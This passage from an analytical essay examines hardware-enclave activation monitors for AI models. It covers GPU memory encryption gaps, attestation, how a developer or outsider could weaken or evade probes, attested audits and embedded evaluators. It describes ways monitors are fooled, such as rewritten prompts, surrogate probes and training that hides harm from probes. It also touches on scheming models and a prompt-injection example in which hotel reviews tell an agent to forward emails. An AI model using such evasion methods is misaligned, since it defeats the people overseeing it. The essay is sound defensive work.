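A large model's weights and activations are mostly in the GPU's own memory, and the sources disagree about whether that memory is encrypted. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips control access to the memory but don't encrypt it. Someone who probed the hardware could therefore recover the model's weights directly. But Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that the memory is encrypted.

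NVIDIA's other documents support Jain and colleagues for the main data-centre chips. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but makes no such statement about Hopper or the B200. In an earlier white paper, NVIDIA explains that the H100, a Hopper chip, has its processor and memory in a single package. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU processes them.

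The H100 and B200 probably leave their memory unencrypted and rely on the package to keep people out, while the RTX PRO 6000 needs encryption because its memory is easier to reach. This is an inference from what NVIDIA states for one product and omits for the others. An owner who wanted to defeat the monitor would have little reason to open a GPU and risk destroying it, because attacking the CPU's memory costs less than $1,000.

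The connections between GPUs may be more exposed than their memory. A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which exchange activations over a link called NVLink. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but according to NVIDIA's documents, Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not. Jain and colleagues describe NVLink as encrypted without mentioning this exception. On a Hopper server, an owner might be able to read activations in transit. If the link also lacks a check for tampering, the owner might be able to change the activations before they reach the tap.

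### Guards and registered chips

TEE.fail is cheap for anyone who can reach the server, so the most direct defence is to keep people away from it. The essay says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An intruder would have to bring the equipment past all of them, install it on a running machine and get the data out. These measures protect well against a burglar and reasonably well against a single dishonest technician.

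Physical security doesn't protect against the company that employs the guards. The main restraint on a cloud company is commercial. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as arguing that stealing from customers makes no business sense when one whistleblower could destroy the company. This argument is plausible for a cloud company with many customers, but much weaker for an AI company that runs its own model in its own building, or for a cloud company acting under a secret government order.

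*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets much stricter rules but has the same problem. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand the most capable states, including operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. The draft requires guarded zones with interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present in a zone at all times. But the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building, and the draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It may be adequate for a company defending itself against spies, but an inspector who suspects the company would be relying on that company's own certificate. The two-person rule would constrain the company only if one of the two people worked for the inspector.

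Another approach is to record where each chip is. An attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not who has it. According to the essay, someone could start Google's published firmware on a machine in their basement and get an attestation that looks the same as one from Google's cloud. Intel has specified a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the essay appeared, Intel had not released the tools for it, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

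This kind of endorsement would stop a stranger from passing off a server at home as one in a well-guarded data centre. It adds no protection when the site's owner is the adversary, because the owner can truthfully sign that the chip is in its building and then attack the chip there.

Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, instead relies on human witnesses who confirm that a particular chip is at a particular provider's site. This evidence doesn't depend on the owner's word, so it is more useful to an inspector. However, a visit only shows where the chip was that day. The owner could attach equipment the next day, and the attack takes minutes. The project also plans continuous monitoring, but so far only the human checks are running. Checking every processor this way would be slow in a large data centre.

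Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, which is to list the individual processors known to be in secure places and release secrets only to them. This would help against a dishonest owner if the inspector controlled those places, for example by holding the only key to a locked room in the company's data centre. According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or started to. An inspector can't exclude the company under inspection, because its machines are the ones that need monitoring.

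### Changes to the hardware

Protection built into the chip can also defend against the machine's owner, because it doesn't depend on who controls the building. One such protection is memory encryption that encrypts the same data differently each time and detects tampering and replay. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had this stronger kind of encryption, but for at most 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that switching to deterministic encryption raised the limit to a terabyte, and they call for research into encryption that is both strong and practical for that much memory.

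An activation monitor might not need a complete solution, because its most sensitive parts are small. Even the axial probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained for Qwen3.5-397B would take only about 15 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. The threshold and the keys would add very little, so all of these would fit in a small region of memory with the older, stronger encryption. The region would also have to hold the attestation key, since protecting the probe would be pointless if the owner could still forge a report. This would require new processors, and the model and the tap would remain outside the region.

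Thiergart and colleagues ask for more extensive changes to GPUs and other AI chips. They require tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including in the compute cores and the chip's memory, and suggest that the chip might erase sensitive data when it detects an attack. They also require encrypted links between chips and separate key storage that the host can't reach. The AI chip would have to control access to its own memory, whereas Blackwell depends on the CPU's enclave for this. If the chip could prove its own state without relying on a CPU enclave, a key stolen from the CPU would be much less useful for forging evidence about the GPU.

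These features would address much of what TEE.fail exposed, but they are requirements in a first draft. The SL5 group aims to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029 and warns that new hardware features take years to develop. The draft also lets each organisation choose its tamper protection based on its own risk assessment, so a dishonest owner could choose something weak. For inspections, someone other than the owner would have to specify and test the protection. Until suitable chips are available, the inspector would have to control the room where the machines are kept or seal the machines in enclosures that erase the keys when opened.

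## The developer that builds both the model and the monitor

Even a tamper-proof chip would run whatever monitor the developer gave it. The developer trains the model, decides which of the probe's training examples count as harmful, sets the threshold, writes the enclave's code and signs the updates. It also publishes the measurement that a verifier should expect. If the hardware reports that measurement, the verifier knows that the developer's chosen monitor ran, but not whether it works well.

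A developer that builds both the model and the monitor is the hardest adversary for a hardware-anchored monitor. If an operator swaps the probe for a weaker one, its measurement won't match the approved value. But a developer can make the weaker probe the approved one, and every later check will pass. The enclave can keep integrity at 1 while the developer sets coverage, recall and response as low as it likes.

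### What the developer can weaken

A bad probe can have good test results. Suppose a developer trains its probe on ten kinds of harmful behaviour, leaves out sabotage of its own safety research, and builds the test set from the same ten kinds. The probe might catch 90% of the test examples and 10% of the sabotage, and the developer could truthfully report a recall of 0.9. The developer could also set a high threshold and cite complaints about false alarms as the reason.

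The developer also decides which runs the monitor covers, and it may exempt its own. OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning, for example, mostly didn't cover research runs like the ones behind the July attack on Hugging Face. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and call this a key source of both benefits and risks. Internal runs have no customer who could demand an attestation, so an exemption could go unnoticed outside the company.

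Training runs are another likely exemption. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that tests of a finished model are not enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It wants outsiders to also examine the training run, including intermediate checkpoints, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. But the weights change at every step of training, so no fixed hash can identify them, and a probe that fits the starting weights may gradually stop working. An enclave could measure the training program and the starting weights instead, and the developer could retest the probe at intervals. Even so, a developer that wants to avoid monitoring could cite these real technical difficulties to justify an exemption.

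Even a good probe can stop working when the developer updates the model. The toy probe with weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and bias −1 gave a token with activation (2, 1, 1) a score of 0.60. If an update swaps the first two entries, the same token has activation (1, 2, 1) and its score drops to 0.29. If the developer then publishes a measurement that covers the new weights and the old probe, the attestation is valid even though the score has changed. Real updates change activations in more complicated ways, so only a new test can show whether the probe still works.

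Such a test doesn't need much data. With n harmful runs, the standard error of a measured recall r is √(r(1 − r)/n). For r = 0.9 and n = 100 this is 3 percentage points, so a drop to 0.8 would usually be detectable. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. New labels may be harder to get than new runs, because a statement that is a lie from one version of a model may be sincere from another.

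A developer can also weaken the probe without editing it, by penalising the model during training whenever the probe flags a run. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer doing harm or by doing harm with activations that the probe no longer detects. The flag rate alone isn't enough to tell which has happened. Suppose 10% of runs on some task were harmful before this training and the probe caught 90% of them. Ignoring false alarms, it flagged 9% of all runs. If it flags 1% afterwards, the share of harmful runs may have fallen to about 1.1%, with the probe still catching 90% of them, or it may still be 10%, with the probe catching only 10% of them.

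A well-meaning developer can train a model against the monitor by accident, for example by removing flagged transcripts from its training data or by releasing whichever checkpoint has the fewest flags. It is uncertain how much this would reduce recall, because the recall figures for deception probes don't come from models trained against them. An outsider could keep a second probe, trained on different examples, whose scores never reach the training process. If the second probe still flags 9% of runs while the first flags 1%, the first has probably lost most of its recall. If both flag rates fall, either the harm has stopped or the training has hidden it from both probes.

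Even after the probe has worked, the developer could undermine the monitor by assigning the alerts to a team too small to read them. An inspector who receives a copy of each alert and the developer's decision on it could at least see how often the developer did nothing.

### A single insider, a careless company and a dishonest one

A disloyal engineer, a hurried team or managers who want the monitor to fail could all produce the same faulty monitor, and a safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others.

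Two-person signing works well against the engineer. Each signer holds a separate key, and the verifier accepts an update only with both signatures. Suppose 50 people can sign, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to sabotage the monitor. If one signature is enough, the chance that at least one of them would do it is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With two required, the chance that at least two such people exist is about 9%, and they would still have to find each other. The protection is weaker if the second signer approves changes without reading them. It disappears if management wants the change, because both signers work for the party the rule is meant to constrain.

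Carelessness is common in enclave software. In *What You Trust Is Insecure*, Niu, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined 241 open-source projects that use Intel's SGX or Arm's similar TrustZone technology. They selected these from 1,547 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, excluding tutorials, demonstrations and projects with fewer than ten stars from users. Of the 241 projects, 61 (25.3%) contained insecure code, such as passwords or keys written directly into the program or missing checks on incoming data. In 32.4% of the projects, programmers had written their own versions of standard cryptographic functions instead of using the official ones, which can introduce logical errors and side channels.

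Implementation mistakes could ruin an activation monitor. If the key that signs alerts is in the source code, anyone who reads the code to check the monitor can also forge its alerts. If the probe's enclave doesn't check the data it receives, a compromised inference program might be able to crash the enclave or take it over.

The 25.3% is not an error rate for AI developers. The study did not select any project for using the virtual-machine enclaves or GPU protection that a large model needs, and only 28 of the 241 projects protect AI models. A large company may also review its code more thoroughly. But resources alone don't prevent such mistakes, since Trail of Bits found 28 issues in WhatsApp's system shortly before launch. A careless developer has no reason to resist an outside review and will usually fix the flaw if the review finds it.

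A dishonest company can pass its own reviews, have as many of its own people sign as the rules require, and choose a test that its probe will pass. Only safeguards it doesn't control can constrain it. In practice, dishonesty may be hard to distinguish from neglect. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If that is true, a monitor could fail at such a company without anyone deciding to deceive an inspector.

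### Tests that belong to one set of weights

A third party could train the probe using its own examples and labels. It wouldn't share the developer's motives and might not have the same blind spots. It would need to run the examples through the model and collect the activations, which it could do inside an enclave so that neither side sees the other's files. However, it would know the model less well than the developer, so some lies would be harder to label. Testing the developer's probe takes much less work than training a new one, since a few thousand runs may be enough.

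An outside test gives little assurance if the developer can then deploy a different model or probe. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent this for tests of language models. The developer encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test program and test data, and both send them to an enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and hashes of the model, the program and the data. The statement goes into a public log. When another enclave later serves the model, it fetches the statement, hashes the weights it has received, and stops if that hash differs from the model hash in the statement.

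For an activation monitor, the statement would also have to include hashes of the probe and its settings, and the result would be the probe's recall and false positive rate. This would largely solve the problem of new versions, because changed weights would have a new hash and couldn't start until someone had tested them with their probe. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

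The prototype tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on general benchmarks, without a probe. It ran on AWS's enclaves, which can't use a GPU. It processed 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. At the enclave's rates, a test with 3,100 runs of 1,000 tokens each would take almost 20 days on one machine but cost only about $180. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, which is affordable for a test a developer runs once per release.

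The researchers had to round the model's weights to four bits each to fit it into the enclave. Their protocol lets a developer prove that a rounded model came from the full one, and they treat an audit of the rounded model as a valid approximation. That may be reasonable for a knowledge test. But rounding also changes the activations, so a probe that works on the rounded model might not work on the full one. The audit of a monitor should therefore use the exact weights that will be deployed.

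A dishonest developer could also submit many probes and publicise the best result. Suppose it tests 20 slightly different probes, each with a true recall of 0.8, on the same 100 harmful runs. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be around 0.87 by luck. The public log should therefore contain every attempt, and the auditor should replace the test data from time to time. The participants also have to trust the enclave's maker, which is AWS in the prototype. They can repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and choose which result to believe, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the test data.

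*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100, so a model of that size can run without rounding. The system can also attest to training by signing hashes of the training data, the settings and the finished model, as evidence that the data and settings produced the model. A verifier could use the same method to confirm that a probe came from a third party's examples. If every stage of the model's training were attested this way, the verifier could also look for a stage that used the probe's scores.

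Training data are often too large for the enclave's memory, so a program reads them from an outside disk in random order, and the host could alter them between readings. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, along with its position in the dataset, and multiplies the hashes together:

H(D) = h(d₁ | 1) × h(d₂ | 2) × … × h(dₙ | n)

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, and the multiplication takes place in a finite field, so the result has a fixed size. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so sampling the records in random order leaves the hash unchanged. Altering a record or moving it to another position changes the hash. The researchers report less than 11% overhead for common operations, but preparing a dataset took 60% longer with the hashing.

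A developer of frontier models could not easily provide the whole chain of statements. PAL\*M's experiments cover complete training only for models up to the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a single GPU. A frontier model's chain would have to include every stage of training, and some stages involve agents that use tools on other machines. The developer could train against the probe during any unattested stage. PAL\*M's threat model also excludes physical attacks, so a developer that owns its machines might extract an attestation key and use it to forge the statements.

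### Shared signatures and shared records

An audit checks the probe at one moment, but requiring a second party's signature can stop the developer from changing the arrangement afterwards. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a protocol in which two parties sign a monitoring plan and an open-source language model in an attested enclave carries it out. The model never evaluates a query outside the plan, and both parties must sign again to change the plan's scope.

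The protocol addresses the opposite worry, that an AI company will monitor too much. It is mainly meant for business customers who don't want the company to keep their conversations but would accept a check for, say, cyberattacks. To constrain a developer that monitors too little, an inspector would sign the monitoring plan in the customer's place. The plan would name the probe, the threshold, the model version, the runs that the monitor must cover and the people who receive the alerts. The developer could then no longer exempt a research project or raise the threshold on its own.

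This gives the inspector a veto over changes that may be urgent. If an update causes thousands of false alarms on a Saturday night, the developer will want a higher threshold before the inspector is back at work. The plan could allow a temporary change that expires after two days, with immediate notice to the inspector, but a developer could abuse this by declaring one emergency after another. Letting the developer make the monitor stricter without the inspector's approval also carries a risk, because a very low threshold could hide genuine alerts among false ones. The inspector also has to understand the plan, since a signature from someone who can't judge the probe adds little. The plan binds only the enclave that runs it, so the developer could still use its copy of the weights to run the model unmonitored elsewhere.

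KNOX, the system from October 2026 in which an attested program checks an agent's actions, gives regulators a different kind of evidence. Duddu and colleagues designed it for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. A planning model turns the user's request into an ordered list of expected tool calls. The attested program allows the agent's next call only if it matches the next one on the list. Where a privacy law applies, a language model also judges whether the call complies with it.

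The system records every action and every decision in a hash chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

In this formula, mᵢ is the hash of record i, and ‖ joins the values. Deleting, changing or reordering a record changes the last value in the chain. Anyone could compute a consistent chain for an invented history, so the hardware also signs the last value. Several regulators can then check the same record without trusting one another or the developer's account of it. The attestations added less than 1% to the running time.

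An activation monitor's log could use the same kind of chain, and a regulator could also use a record of actions to check the probe. Suppose the regulator reviews the blocked actions, judges 40 of them harmful, and finds that the probe flagged only 10 of those runs. The regulator would then know that the probe misses most harm of this kind, even if the developer reports high recall.

KNOX has limits as a defence against a developer. It records actions rather than activations, so it can miss a harmful aim that the agent pursues through permitted calls. Its threat model covers an attacker who plants instructions in the outside content the agent reads. It assumes the models come from trusted public sources, so it doesn't cover a developer who trained a weakness into the planning model. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware's signature doesn't directly show whether the system installed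 its filters on tools' operating-system calls. The tests used simulated tools that returned placeholder responses. An agent that has to write and debug software also could not easily follow a list of calls fixed in advance.

### Inspecting a probe without publishing it

All these remedies require someone outside the company to know what the probe detects. If the developer published the probe, anyone could check it for omissions, but people who want to evade it would have the same information. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* raises this problem for a public text filter, which anyone can run on their own computer.

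Publication is somewhat less dangerous for an activation probe, because scoring a text with it also requires the model's activations, which a user of a closed model doesn't have. Only someone with the weights could make full use of a published probe. That could be an insider or a thief, or anyone if the weights are public. A list of the harms in the probe's training data would be useful to a much wider group, because it would show which harms the developer had left out. The list is also what an outsider most needs to judge the probe.

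The auditor also has to keep its test data secret, because a developer that sees the data can train the probe on it and make the score meaningless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that external evaluations have to protect both sides, and considers cryptography and secure hardware as ways to do it. An attested audit comes close to this, since it discloses a result without revealing the model or the test, but the public still has to trust the person who wrote the test.

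A reasonable compromise is to publish the tap and enclave code and the test results, but show the probe's parameters, training data and threshold only to a few trusted auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar justification for the company's current arrangements, explaining that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

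This worked only partly when METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted material. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others speed up their own development. A company could defend secrecy about a probe in much the same way, and readers would again have the auditor's conclusion without most of the evidence.

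The auditors' independence matters more when nobody can check their work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator, and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. The AI companies also choose their evaluators. Attested audits could reduce how much the public has to trust the auditors, because others could confirm that a reported score came from a real test of the deployed weights. The public would still have to trust the auditors' judgement about what to test. An inspector could improve on this by appointing some of the auditors itself and having each write a separate test.

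### What developers had agreed to by late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

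Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. OpenAI chose four organisations, including Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

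| Evaluator | Scope | Access that bears on monitors |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring records for that run, with a separate assessment of the monitors still under negotiation |
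| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the company's alignment evaluations | Evaluation results and safety documents, with no monitoring records among the listed items |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of the model's internals | Monitoring of training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

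OpenAI's commitments include some access to its internal monitors. Apollo Research will examine whether the company's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against it, which is a question about recall. METR's records cover one training run, of a kind that a developer might otherwise exempt. OpenAI and METR had already stress-tested a monitor once, but the proposed assessment of the monitors depends on an agreement about its scope.

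The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four pilots but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves the evaluators' team members and can choose which staff they speak to. A dishonest developer could use these powers to keep evaluators away from the people who know about a weak monitor. The restrictions would matter less with a careless developer, whose staff have nothing to hide and may be glad of the help.

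Anthropic's terms look broader, and the exclusions that CNA reports do not include internal monitors. The exclusion of model architecture could still hinder a proper inspection, because the size of a linear probe reveals the width of the model's layers and the tap's settings show which layers it reads. An evaluator who is not allowed to see the architecture might have to judge the probe from its scores alone, without checking that the tap reads what the developer claims.

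An evaluator with good access can discover a weak probe and report it, though parts of the report may be redacted. To stop the developer from using the probe, the evaluator would need a power such as a required second signature on the monitoring plan, and the developer would have to be unable to run the model without that signature.

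## Users, intruders and thieves from outside

An outside attacker can't choose the probe, approve a measurement or decide who reads the alerts. How much the enclave helps against outsiders depends on what they can reach, so this section distinguishes five kinds. A hostile user asks the model for harmful help through the ordinary service. A prompt injector plants instructions in a web page or an email that an agent reads and obeys. An intruder takes control of the host. Another tenant rents part of the same machine to run its own programs. A thief copies the weights and runs the model somewhere else.

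The hostile user and the author of the web page have no control over the server, so coverage and integrity are 1 even without an enclave. The outcome depends only on recall and the response to a flag.

### Requests for help with a cyberattack

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because a security engineer testing a company's defences may send almost the same request as an attacker. The probe they selected for further experiments missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. It flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks and 0.7% of short prompts on unrelated subjects.

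The probes were trained mostly on short prompts, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens. In very long prompts made up mostly of program code, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.1% of harmful requests, because the harmless tokens diluted the harmful ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.9%.

The selected probe, which relies on the highest-scoring window of ten tokens, missed 3.0% of the long attacks. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts lowered the figure to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. Looking for the highest score anywhere in a long prompt risks false alarms, because a million tokens give many chances for one. One variant caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, whereas the selected probe flagged 1.2%.

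A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

The probe did much worse against disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite each attack prompt once, without any feedback from the probe, and the selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Refining the prompts over several rounds did not make the attack significantly more successful, so an attacker wouldn't need much persistence. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

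### A system that testers rarely broke

Anthropic has reported much better results against determined users, though for a different kind of request, those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse.

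A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. It passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then combines the two scores before the squeezing step:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the language model alone decides the doubtful cases. Here the probe's score still has slightly more than half the weight. Keeping it makes sense because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and the combination let fewer jailbreaks through than either alone.

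For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its decisions. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, and it used about one fortieth as much compute as a Haiku-sized classifier that reads everything. Testers then spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight target questions, but didn't find one. After 30 hours of testing, they found one serious weakness, meaning a method that worked on more than five of the questions.

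These results are good evidence that the system is hard to break, but not that the probe made it harder to break. Testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on an earlier version, which had two language-model classifiers and no probe. At that rate, they would find 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. The results better support the conclusion that the probe cut the computation needed by a factor of eight without an obvious loss of robustness. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the earlier version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. A similar group might succeed against the newer one.

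The tasks probably account for much of the difference between Google's results and Anthropic's. Far more people have an innocent reason to ask about a software vulnerability than to ask for detailed instructions for a nerve agent, which few do. Anthropic's system also reads the answer, so a user who disguises the question still has to get the harmful content past the probe.

### Instructions planted in web pages

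Prompt injection is harder to recognise from activations because the action itself may be harmless. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise hotel reviews, and one review contains an instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. Forwarding an email is normal work for an agent, so a probe trained on requests for cyberattacks may not detect it. If the agent has mistaken the instruction for the user's own, there is also no lie for a deception probe to detect. A probe for prompt injection needs to detect that the agent is following instructions from the wrong source.

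*AASE* (2026), a paper that Google lists among its research publications, includes a probe for this purpose. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.88 on all seven models in the study.

An AUROC of 0.88 may be too weak for a busy service. If the scores of the two groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, it would correspond to a recall of about 25% at a false positive rate of 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the real distributions may have a different shape. The probe's main attraction is its speed, since it adds only 0.002 milliseconds to the model's own work. The probes also separated the groups almost as well when the researchers rounded the models' weights to four bits, which makes it somewhat less likely that rounding alone would ruin a probe.

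A check on actions may protect better against injection than any probe. The attested program in KNOX, for example, would block the forwarded emails if the original plan contained only calls that read reviews. Such a check doesn't depend on what can be read from the activations, and against a web author it works just as well on an ordinary server.

### Keeping the probe secret

The enclave helps against outsiders who send only text in just one way, by keeping the probe secret. Without the enclave, an employee might leak the probe's parameters or an intruder might copy them, and anyone who also had the model could then practise evading the probe in private.

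The value of this secrecy depends on whether an attacker can imitate the probe well enough. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026). Their attacker has the original model and knows how the monitor works, but doesn't have the deployed probe and never sees its decisions. They set each monitor's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%.

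With the strongest attack method tested, 75% of the harmful answers evaded an ordinary probe when the attacker ignored the monitor, and 93% did when the attacker first practised against a probe of their own. Keeping the monitor's probe secret gave little protection, because probes trained on similar examples learn similar weights. Even if an enclave hid the probe's file perfectly, an attacker could still produce a close approximation.

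Aremu and colleagues therefore add a signal that nobody can rediscover from the public model. A secret key generates a random direction w in the space of activations. They fine-tune the model so that its activations h point towards w when it gives a harmful answer and away from w otherwise. The monitor measures the cosine similarity:

cos(h, w) = (h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to right angles. With 5,376 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/√5,376, or 0.014, in magnitude. An attacker who practises against a monitor with a different key is therefore practising against a direction unrelated to the real one.

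Attacks prepared in this way evaded the real monitor 37% of the time on average, and between 24% and 59% of the time for particular pairs of keys. When attackers practised against four keys at once, only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts evaded all four monitors, and six of those 16 (38%) evaded a fifth. A sample of 16 is too small for a precise estimate, but it gives no sign that practising against more keys improves the attack.

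However, the 37% figure overstates the protection. The same attack method evaded the watermark 68% of the time when the attacker ignored the monitor, so a sensible attacker wouldn't practise against other keys. If attackers choose whichever approach works best, they evade the watermark roughly 68% of the time and the ordinary probe roughly 93% of the time. These figures come from different sets of prompts, so the gap is approximate. The watermark still seems better, but it misses most of the harmful answers from this attack.

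The watermark also requires changing the model, which lowered its average score on a programming benchmark by 2.2 percentage points and on others by less. Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker never learns whether the monitor has flagged a prompt, but if the monitor blocks answers, a visible refusal reveals this. A company could send silent alerts instead, which would hide the flag from the attacker but let the harmful answer through. It could also close an account after a few refusals, which would limit how much the attacker could learn from each account.

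In such a design, the enclave would need to protect both the key and the fine-tuned weights. Hiding the key alone would not be enough, because someone with the weights could probably work out the secret direction from the activations. Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who have the weights.

### An intruder on the host

The enclave becomes much more useful once an outsider has administrator rights on the server. On an ordinary machine, an intruder with these rights can switch off the probe, copy the weights and read customers' conversations. With an enclave and key release, the intruder faces the same barriers as a dishonest operator, and any requests sent to the model from inside the company's network still pass through the probe.

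The operator is now on the defender's side. It wants to know about a wrong measurement or a gap in the numbered alerts, so no outside inspector has to demand the evidence. It can disconnect the machine as soon as it finds either problem. The intruder is also less likely than the building's owner to have physical access to the chips.

An intruder with administrator rights can still cause a lot of disruption by shutting down the virtual machines, cutting their network connections, or deleting the encrypted weights and any logs stored on the host. The monitor adds another way to disrupt the service, because the enclave in the reference design waits for acknowledgements of its alerts. An intruder can therefore take the model offline by blocking a few small messages.

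The greatest danger may be the company's reaction to such an outage. Suppose a hospital depends on the model and the company keeps an unmonitored backup for emergencies. An intruder can block the alert channel to force a switch to the backup, then misuse it without breaking the enclave. Backup servers therefore need the same approved monitor and key release as the main ones. The company also has to accept that an attack on the alert channel may interrupt service, or keep a less capable model for emergencies.

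A clever intruder might avoid the host and attack the systems that determine what the enclave trusts. An intruder who controlled the key broker could approve the measurement of a program with no probe, so the broker should run on separate machines with separate administrators. If the intruder controlled the inference software inside the enclave, as in the NEAR AI breach, they would already be past the hardware's protection.

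### Tenants who share a GPU

A tenant starts with fewer rights than an intruder but may be able to gain more through faults in shared memory. Rowhammer attacks let an ordinary program corrupt memory it has no permission to change. Researchers had demonstrated them on main memory for years before extending them to GPUs.

The results so far concern workstation GPUs with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) demonstrated attacks that start on the GPU and extend to other parts of the machine. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gained complete access to a GPU's memory from a program with no special rights. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then tested NVIDIA's recommended defence of switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the memory repair single errors and detect double ones.

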